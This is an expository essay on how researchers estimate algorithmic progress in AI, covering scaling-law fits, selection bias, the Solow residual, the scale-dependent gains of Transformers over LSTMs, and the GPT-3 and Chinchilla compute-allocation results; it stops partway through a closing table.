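L = E + (A / N<sup>α</sup>) · e<sup>−a(Y − Y₀)</sup> + (B / D<sup>β</sup>) · e<sup>−b(Y − Y₀)</sup>

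L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources. The second and third terms are the extra loss from a finite network and from finite text. Each of these two terms shrinks as its resource grows, at a rate set by the exponent α or β. Each also shrinks with time, at a rate set by a or b, even if the resources stay the same. The constants A and B set the size of the two terms.

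A year of progress reduces the second term as much as multiplying the parameters by e<sup>a/α</sup>, so "effective parameters" double every (α/a) × ln 2 years. Similarly, effective text doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If effective parameters and effective text each doubled every two years, for example, effective compute would double every year.

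Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 models published from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They usually dropped E because they couldn't estimate it reliably from the data. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7× a year.

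The uncertainty around that number has grown, though the central estimate has stayed the same. In the March 2024 version, the 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The researchers later updated the data, and Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives the interval as 2 to about 20 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year.

Ho and colleagues divided the credit in two ways. The first extends the trends from 2014 to 2023. Over that period, better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Algorithms therefore account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The researchers warned that the data contained no observed gain of even 10,000×.

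The second method uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from one particular model to another. It attributes only 5–40% to algorithms and 60–95% to larger networks and more text. For example, scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and algorithms account for 19%. Scaling accounts for 95% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 a year later. These shares divide the fall in perplexity, a measure based on the loss, rather than the growth in effective compute. They also cover pairs of models whose compute grew at very different rates. The same fitted equation can therefore give algorithms 42% of one total and 19% of another.

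Both ways of counting treat more text as scaling, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu kept data separate from compute. Better text, however, counts as algorithmic progress, because the equation includes the amount of text but not its quality.

### Selection bias and the newer estimates

A fitted equation can separate the effects of compute and algorithms only if models from the same date used different amounts of compute, because the effects of two things that always improve together can't be told apart. In a LessWrong discussion of the vision paper, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant noted that researchers increase their compute at similar rates, and that models with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help a great deal in separating the two effects.

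Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a further problem. Laboratories differ in the quality of their methods, which the data don't record, and that quality may affect how much compute they choose to use. In an invented example, two laboratories release models in the same year, and the one with ten times the compute scores 10 points higher. The fitted equation will attribute all 10 points to compute. But the richer laboratory also had better methods, worth 4 of those points, so the compute was worth only 6. Some years later, everyone has ten times more compute and scores 12 points higher. The equation attributes 10 points to compute and 2 to better methods, when each contributed 6. Expressed as an equivalent increase in compute, the estimated gain from methods is 1.6×, when the true gain was 10×.

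The error goes the other way if the laboratories with the best methods have the least compute, perhaps because they had to economise. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and progress in methods looks faster than it is. According to Epoch AI's review, methods could be improving up to nine times more slowly than the 2024 estimate. Ho, who co-wrote that estimate, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Nobody has established which kind of laboratory is more common, so the direction of the error is also unknown.

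Mertens and colleagues (2026) compared developers directly by fitting scaling laws to about 800 models released from 2022 to 2025, with a separate efficiency level for each developer. Among the most capable models, they attributed 80–90% of the differences in performance to training compute, so techniques that one company has and its rivals lack can explain only a small part. Such techniques mattered more for smaller models. But these shares measure differences between models, so they don't count methods that every leading company adopts, even if those methods contribute a lot to progress over time. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold. Much of the hidden variation in quality is therefore within companies, and adjusting for the developer probably doesn't remove Whitfill's problem.

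Another way to reduce the bias is to measure the effect of compute only among models made with the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within each generation of Llama, the models differed mainly in training compute, so the slope of capability against compute showed the effect of compute alone. They then calculated how much capability had risen each year beyond what growth in compute would explain, and converted that remainder into an equivalent increase in compute. The central result is a gain equivalent to 6× more compute each year.

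The result varies a lot with the model generation used to estimate the slope. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and including the uncertainty in each, the range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from all models together, they got about 3×. They expected a lower figure because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope for compute includes some of the gains from better methods.

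Some researchers directly measure how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. Scher (2025) found a median gain of 16× a year this way. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho and colleagues tried a similar approach as a check and got estimates from 2× to 400×, depending on the level of capability. The method is very sensitive to pairs of models released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be more than 200-million-fold.

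| Estimate | What it rests on | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision networks retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Equation fitted to vision models | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to language models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Later models matching earlier ones | 16×, overall guess 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
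| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× across Llama generations |
| Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI | Judgement based on the other estimates | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The newer central estimates are mostly higher, but this doesn't show that progress has sped up. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on general text, while the newer estimates include some of the gains from later stages. They also rely on benchmarks that developers may target, which would exaggerate the gain. Ho's 10× is an informal guess meant to cover all training, and he wrote that it might change from one day to the next.

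Ho's review also compares two models directly, without fitting a curve across laboratories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this, Ho estimated that methods had improved by 2–5× a year. A gain of several times a year seems fairly well supported, but choosing between 3× and 10× depends mostly on which assumptions one finds least bad.

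### What goes into the remainder

Economists have argued about a very similar calculation since the 1950s. In 1957, Robert Solow estimated that about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour of work from 1909 to 1949 came from workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings. He subtracted that share from the total and attributed the remaining seven eighths to technical change, which he hadn't measured. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar one a year earlier, described it as a "measure of our ignorance".

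Algorithmic progress in the fitted studies is a residual of the same kind. The equations include the date but no information about any algorithm, so whatever made later models better at a given size counts as algorithmic progress, including new designs, cleaner text and perhaps ways of running the tests that raise scores. Ho's review gives a reason to suspect that the residual includes more than new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

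Hernandez and Brown's 44× figure is better grounded, because they ran most of the networks themselves. Anyone with a few GPUs can train an old network and a new one side by side, whereas Solow couldn't run the 1909 economy with 1949 machines. Hernandez and Brown still couldn't say precisely which changes produced the gain. They credited several, including batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, and warned that the gains might not combine predictably.

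The economist Richard Nelson raised a similar objection to growth accounting in 1981. He compared the inputs to growth to the ingredients of a cake. A baker can test the effect of slightly more sugar or slightly less flour, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a good cake is due to the flour. Lewontin's example of fertiliser and water shows the same difficulty.

The AI studies avoid this problem by assumption. In the main equation of the 2024 study, a year of progress multiplies a network's effective parameters and text by factors that don't depend on its size, which rules out methods that help only at large scale. Ho and colleagues also tested versions that would allow such methods by letting the exponents change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well. Their data can't determine whether Nelson's objection applies to language models, and the shares of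 credit depend on whether it does.

Charles Hulten, another economist, pointed out that some growth in capital results from better technology. Suppose new technology raises output by 2% a year with the same inputs, and people always invest the same fraction of what they produce. Capital then grows along with output. If a 3% rise in capital adds 1% to output, the economy settles at 3% growth a year. Growth accounting credits two thirds of that to technology and one third to capital, even though neither output nor capital would have kept growing without the new technology.

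Developers have likewise bought more chips partly because better methods made the chips worth buying. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's direct gain at about 7×, but added that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. On Hulten's reasoning, some of the 60–95% that they credited to scaling belongs to the ideas that made scaling worthwhile. Better methods could also depend on compute, since laboratories use compute to find them.

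Defenders of the estimates can accept most of this and reply that a forecaster doesn't need to divide the credit. If training compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year, regardless of what caused each increase. The estimates also help predict how soon a second developer can match a leading model on a smaller budget, which matters to anyone worried about dangerous capabilities spreading. Hernandez and Brown had similar practical aims, and said that a good model of AI progress should include measures of both hardware and algorithms.

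This is a good reply as long as compute and methods keep growing roughly as they have. It is much weaker for forecasts where one of them stops, because the estimates come from years when both were growing. Ho reports in his review that models kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence that methods can improve without much more compute. But one year is a short test, and Ho thought better data was the more likely explanation.

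### Same performance, less compute

The trend studies mainly address whether later methods perform better with the same compute, but they do so by measuring how much less compute a later method needs to reach the same performance. Later methods clearly need less for both images and text. The most direct evidence comes from the retrained vision networks and the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

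The vision results help show whether newer methods would have worked on earlier compute budgets, but only at one scale. AlexNet's creators had more than enough compute in 2012 for EfficientNet's training run, but the same methods might not have helped on much smaller budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that Karpathy, in his work on the 1989 digit reader, also tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the old network, and it did badly. The language studies can't show whether a method's gain depends on scale, because their main equations assume it is the same at every scale.

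Ho and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared old and new SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems. So the new solvers would have helped on the old machines about as much as two decades of better hardware helped the old solvers. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent test for language models over a comparable period.

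These estimates don't help answer the discovery question, because they count only the compute in the final training run. For example, EfficientNet's designers credited much of its performance to architecture search, in which a program tries many candidate networks and keeps the designs that work best. Hernandez and Brown counted the compute for the finished network's four training passes but not the compute used to find its design.

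## From LSTM to Transformer: an idea whose value grows with compute

Most of the equations in the trend studies assume that a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, however much compute is used. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, probably the most important change in language model design in the past decade, seems to violate that assumption.

An LSTM (long short-term memory), a network introduced in 1997, reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps a running memory of fixed size, and adjustable gates control what enters and leaves it. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead uses attention, which lets it draw directly on every earlier token in the passage when it predicts the next one. The usual explanation for its advantage on large compute budgets is that an LSTM has to compress everything it has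 read into its memory, which limits how much a bigger network or more text can help. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs, while an LSTM has to finish each step before it starts the next. Like AlexNet's fast GPU code, this parallelism saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't count towards a compute-equivalent gain.

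### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models a year earlier. They began with ablation, which means changing one component of a finished system and measuring how much worse the system gets. They replaced the components of a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time, with older ones, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

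Most of the gains were small. A newer type of unit gave a gain of 1.17×, and a newer way of marking each token's position in the passage gave 1.44×. Different schedules for shrinking the network's adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%. The biggest gains came from moving the step that rescales values inside the network (1.87×) and from a newer rule for adjusting the connections (1.67×). These gains were generally smaller than those reported in the papers that first proposed the methods, and later papers that used the methods as baselines also found smaller gains.

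The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to older versions. Multiplying the four separate gains suggests that the modern Transformer should need about 3.6 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. When they included the switch from an LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×. (These are the figures in the second and latest version of the paper. The first version had 16.7× and 6.3×.)

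They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Measuring a modern engine's value by swapping in a Model T engine would therefore overestimate it. Removing inputs one at a time also overcounted the gain in the first section's invented example.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked in other papers for gains they couldn't easily test, such as from better ways of splitting text into tokens. They estimated that these contributed less than another factor of 10. At small scales, the total was therefore below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

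### A steeper curve

They next tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million, using 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Even the largest was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each design, they fitted the equation

L = 1.9 + A · C<sup>−α</sup>

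where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. It came out as 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and about 19% of the modern Transformer's.

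The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows strongly with scale. In the first version of the paper, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the gain from the later refinements seems roughly independent of scale in this range.

The second scale-dependent change they identified was the Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between network size and training text. Instead of training models to measure the gain, they assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier rule from OpenAI researchers. By their formula, the two rules give almost the same result at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but the newer one is about 7 times as compute-efficient at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

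Finally, they combined these results and extended them to the compute budgets of leading models. The latest version of the paper gives a total gain of 3,360× by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The other 12% is a factor of about 2.7, the product of 1.33× for the later refinements and an assumed 2× for another technique, mixture of experts.

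The total has changed considerably between versions. The first version gave 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives 6,930×. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed at 88–91%. The latest total leaves a factor of about 6.5 in the original 22,000× unexplained. Better data or many small innovations might account for some of it.

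### How one switch can look like years of progress

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers and never improve their methods again, while their compute budgets grow by 4.2× a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The table shows roughly what the researchers' latest fitted curves imply if the first Transformer uses 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

| Year | Training compute (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the first Transformer's method |
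|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 90× | 1× |
| 1 | 4.2 | 670 | 160× | 1× |
| 2 | 18 | 4,900 | 280× | 1× |
| 3 | 74 | 36,000 | 480× | 1× |
| 4 | 310 | 260,000 | 850× | 1× |

Methods seem to improve by about 75% a year when measured against an LSTM, even though nobody has had a new idea since year 0. They don't improve at all when measured against the first Transformer. Both measurements are correct and differ only in the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues did a similar calculation with amounts of compute close to those used for real leading models, and found apparent progress of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary Transformers.

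The division of credit also depends on the reference model. Over the four years in the table, training compute grows about 310-fold, while effective compute, measured against an LSTM, grows about 2,900-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 28% of the growth in effective compute is therefore credited to better methods, even though methods didn't change during that period. If the Transformer is the reference, all the credit goes to compute.

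Forethought used figures from the first version of the paper to show how much this matters for the historical record. Efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 on developers' actual budgets, but would have risen only 155× if every model had trained on 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months on actual budgets, close to the earlier 8-month estimate, and about 13 months on the fixed budget. Even the slower rate is a little misleading, because nearly all of the 155× comes from the single switch to Transformers, and progress at this scale was otherwise very slow.

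The benchmark study that estimated a gain of 6× a year has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise capability by the same amount on every budget, but acknowledged that the gain might be greater on larger ones. To check, they would have needed to measure progress separately at several fixed budgets of very different sizes, which they left for future work.

### Sorting methods by whether they need compute

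*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier project in which Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tried to separate methods that need a lot of compute from those that don't. They called a method compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scales and continue as compute grows, and compute-dependent if it gives little benefit, or even does harm, without a lot of compute. They sorted methods mainly by checking in published papers whether each one appeared in small models or only in large ones.

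They also ran tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Josephson estimated from the literature that the Transformer's gain was 10–50× at large scale and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains.

The experiments give little support to that conclusion. Only one of the tested methods, multi-query attention, was in the compute-dependent group. It produced no gain in training, but it is meant to reduce the memory a model needs when it runs, which the team didn't measure. The test therefore doesn't show whether its benefit depends on scale. The 3.5× figure is also problematic because one of the three methods was FlashAttention, which, according to Gundlach and colleagues, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Any gain from it therefore isn't a saving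 in training compute as defined here.

The two projects also use categories that sound alike but mean different things. Josephson's main example of a compute-dependent method is the Transformer, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of several times over an LSTM on very small compute budgets. The Transformer is scale-dependent because its gain grows with compute, but it is useful without a large budget. By Josephson's definition it should probably count as compute-independent, which would move most of the 99% into that category.

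### How far to trust the extrapolation

The biggest weakness in Gundlach and colleagues' work is how far it extrapolates from its experiments. Anson Ho, who reviewed the first version for Epoch AI, noted that the runs used between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and under 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs, but the paper drew conclusions about budgets of 10<sup>23</sup>. He called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The curves might bend somewhere in between, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

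A small error in the slope would also have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's α 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP as measured. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they didn't hold the loss fixed at any measured point, the gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. They reasonably prefer the first test, because the second also changes the loss at scales where they had measurements. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so the general pattern is much better supported than any particular total.

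The slope also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so the team found very little published guidance for the LSTM. Turning off dropout, which earlier LSTMs had used to cope with small datasets, reduced the loss of one network from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also followed an older recipe in which the learning signal passes back through only 32 tokens, although the training passages were 128 tokens long, and this may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. They accept that better settings could shrink the gap or change its slope.

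Evidence from other research is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs when modelling speech. But they also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues in which several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, improved at similar rates as training data grew. The 2022 study varied data instead of total compute, so it doesn't directly contradict the other results, but it is a reason not to rely too much on one set of small experiments.

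Another objection is that the experiments covered only pretraining loss and left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning at this stage probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that measures them as a function of compute. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data either. They cite one comparison of training datasets with a claimed 10× gain for the best, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

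Some gains may shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering, which means removing low-quality text before training. According to that paper, filtering helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is better to keep all the text. If so, small experiments would overstate the value of filtering, just as they understate the value of the Transformer.

Mixture of experts may be another method whose gain depends on scale. The network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have very many parameters while using a small fraction of them for any one token. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2× from the literature, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law in which the advantage over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. The law predicts a gain of over 7×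 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP when about 3% of the experts are active. Forethought cites another paper that estimates a gain of 20× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

These two estimates don't agree well, since the larger gain comes from the smaller budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also gives a theoretical analysis in which adding experts sometimes changes mainly the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. The gain would then stay about the same at every scale. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gains from newer ways of increasing the number of experts might depend on scale, but these methods fall outside the years they studied. If the gain grows with scale, their 88% is too low, and progress measured against an ordinary Transformer would no longer be zero.

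### Finding the methods that the budget rewards

Even if the measurements are right, they may reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this argument in an appendix. They begin with the usual equation, in which C stands for capability (not compute), A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

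C = A × T

Under this equation, making algorithms ten times better always makes capability ten times greater. They compare it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so both equations give a capability of 100. If better algorithms raise A to 1,000, the first equation gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then also rises to 1,000, both equations give 1,000,000. In the second equation, capability can't exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

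The truth lies somewhere between the two equations. Cunningham and colleagues write that the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the first equation is wrong, which is too strong a claim to base on one set of small runs. But the second equation doesn't fit the experiments either, because the Transformer was already several times better than the LSTM at the smallest scales at which Gundlach and colleagues compared the two.

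Cunningham and colleagues then ask why the known methods favour large budgets. Good methods may do so inherently, or researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. A laboratory with little compute has no reason to look for a method that helps only at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and couldn't confirm that it worked. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when the relative supply of inputs influences which inventions people pursue.

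If this is right, the 88% reflects which methods people chose to look for, and a world with less compute might have produced a different set of useful ideas. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has observed the whole field working for years without growth in compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial example. Josephson notes that it faced export controls on advanced chips and trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. The shortage may well have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. But Josephson classes its most important methods as compute-dependent, and 2.8 million GPU hours is still a very large amount of compute, so the case is weak evidence of what researchers would find with only a small amount.

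### The three questions for the Transformer

The Transformer clearly improved results with the same amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× gain over an LSTM even with tiny networks. The gain at the scale of modern models is almost certainly larger, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

The Transformer would probably have helped on earlier budgets too. AlexNet's training run in 2012 used around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. On the fitted curves, a Transformer with that budget would be well over 10 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, if its developers also had modern settings and enough text. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the gain would be in the thousands. So the idea would have been valuable in 2012, but most of the gain that trend studies now measure came from later growth in compute. If the curves held at very small scales, the advantage would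 disappear at around 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, which is still over a hundred times more than LeCun used for his 1989 digit reader. That agrees with Karpathy's poor result when he tried a miniature vision transformer on the old network's compute, although images and text may not behave alike.

Discovering the Transformer took only a modest amount of compute. Its inventors trained it for translation with around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and they valued it partly because it trained quickly on parallel chips, so the available hardware influenced what they looked for. It was much harder to know how far its advantage over the LSTM would grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues could estimate this with eight GPUs in three days, but they relied on training settings and scaling laws that other researchers had found using far more compute.

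## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: knowing how much to scale, and what

Laboratories that had the Transformer still had to decide how large a network to train and how much text to train it on. Two well-known language models came mainly from changing those choices. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a far larger version of an existing model and used over a hundred times as much compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) used about as much compute as an existing model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text.

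### GPT-3 as a bet on scale

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, up from 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. The two worked in much the same way, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions only one difference in design, in the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each layer can use. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues described their approach as GPT-2's with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the network, the dataset and the length of training.

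*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains why training a Transformer takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, according to figures from Karpathy in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which suggests a budget above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

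The extra compute produced a model that people could use in a new way. Developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between ten and a hundred examples in GPT-3's prompt, without changing its parameters. OpenAI had already tried this kind of prompting with GPT-2, which answered only 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with no examples and 29.9% with 64.

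If GPT-3 contained a new insight, it was the belief that using this much compute would be worthwhile. OpenAI had two kinds of evidence for that. The first was a series of earlier Transformers, ranging from 100 million to 17 billion parameters, each of which had improved on smaller ones. The second was a study by Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GPT-3. They had trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, while loss fell smoothly as compute grew, with no sign of levelling off. On their curve, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times more by about 21%.

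So OpenAI could predict GPT-3's loss fairly well before training it, but nobody could predict as confidently what a model with a 21% lower loss would be able to do. Brown and colleagues called it only "plausible" that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve with scale. They tested this by training seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, alongside the full one. Scores with examples in the prompt rose faster with size than scores without them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. An earlier laboratory that had thought of putting examples in the prompt would therefore have gained little from it on the budgets of its time.

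GPT-3 supports the view that most past progress in AI came from a growing willingness and ability to run larger experiments. On this view, earlier researchers stopped scaling because they had little data, their methods broke down beyond a certain size, or more compute no longer seemed to help. Their successors prepared more data, kept training stable at larger sizes and kept scaling. There may have been very little algorithmic improvement, if that means only better ways of learning from the same data.

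The argument fits GPT-3 well, but willingness isn't a resource in the way chips are. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had trained the models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and at least the last two could have afforded a much larger one. OpenAI went ahead because it had reasons to expect a good result, and those reasons were knowledge about what to try, even though they involved no new design. The ability to run the experiment was also partly know-how. One participant in the workshop on GPT-3 compared the model to a particle accelerator experiment because it needed people with many kinds of expertise. The argument is weaker for the Transformer, which did better than the LSTM on equal compute. Chinchilla also shows that a laboratory willing to scale can waste compute by scaling the wrong thing.

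### The same compute, divided differently

Kaplan and colleagues had also found that larger networks learn more from each token, and concluded that most new compute should go into network size. They estimated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its network about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. After GPT-3, several companies trained bigger networks while keeping the text at around 300 billion tokens.

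Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training over 400 language models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters. First, they trained each size of network for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried networks of many sizes on each. Networks that were too small did badly, as did networks so large that they had seen too little text, so the best size for each budget lay in between. Third, they fitted an equation to all the runs. All three methods indicated that network size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so a laboratory that doubles one should double the other.

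They then trained Chinchilla to test the result at the scale of Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

By the rule of thumb, Chinchilla used 17% more compute, but the rule is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Even a 17% difference would be too small to explain the results.

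| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its overall score also exceeded the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less compute to run.

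The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the split, because DeepMind also changed the rule for adjusting the connections, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly altered the mixture of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter network, the first two changes clearly helped by themselves. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which made it more likely that its training data included the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the perplexity scores.

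"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports a smaller, better controlled experiment. It compares two networks with the same settings and proportions, each trained on 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size given by Kaplan's rule, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the paper's own recommendation. The smaller network finished with the lower loss.

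The fitted equation shows what Gopher lacked. With N parameters and D tokens, the predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25. Nearly all of its avoidable loss came from too little text, and a larger network would hardly have helped. For Chinchilla, the terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the total falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much compute each large model could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split between network size and amount of text.

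| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
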